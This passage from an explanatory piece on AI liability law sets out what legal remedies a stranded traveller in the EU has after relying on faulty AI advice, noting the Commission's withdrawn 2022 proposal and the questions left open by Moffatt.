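A stranded traveller in the EU can still sue under national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The traveller therefore still faces the questions that *Moffatt* left open: whether the developer owed them any duty, whether it was careless, and whether they should have checked the advice.
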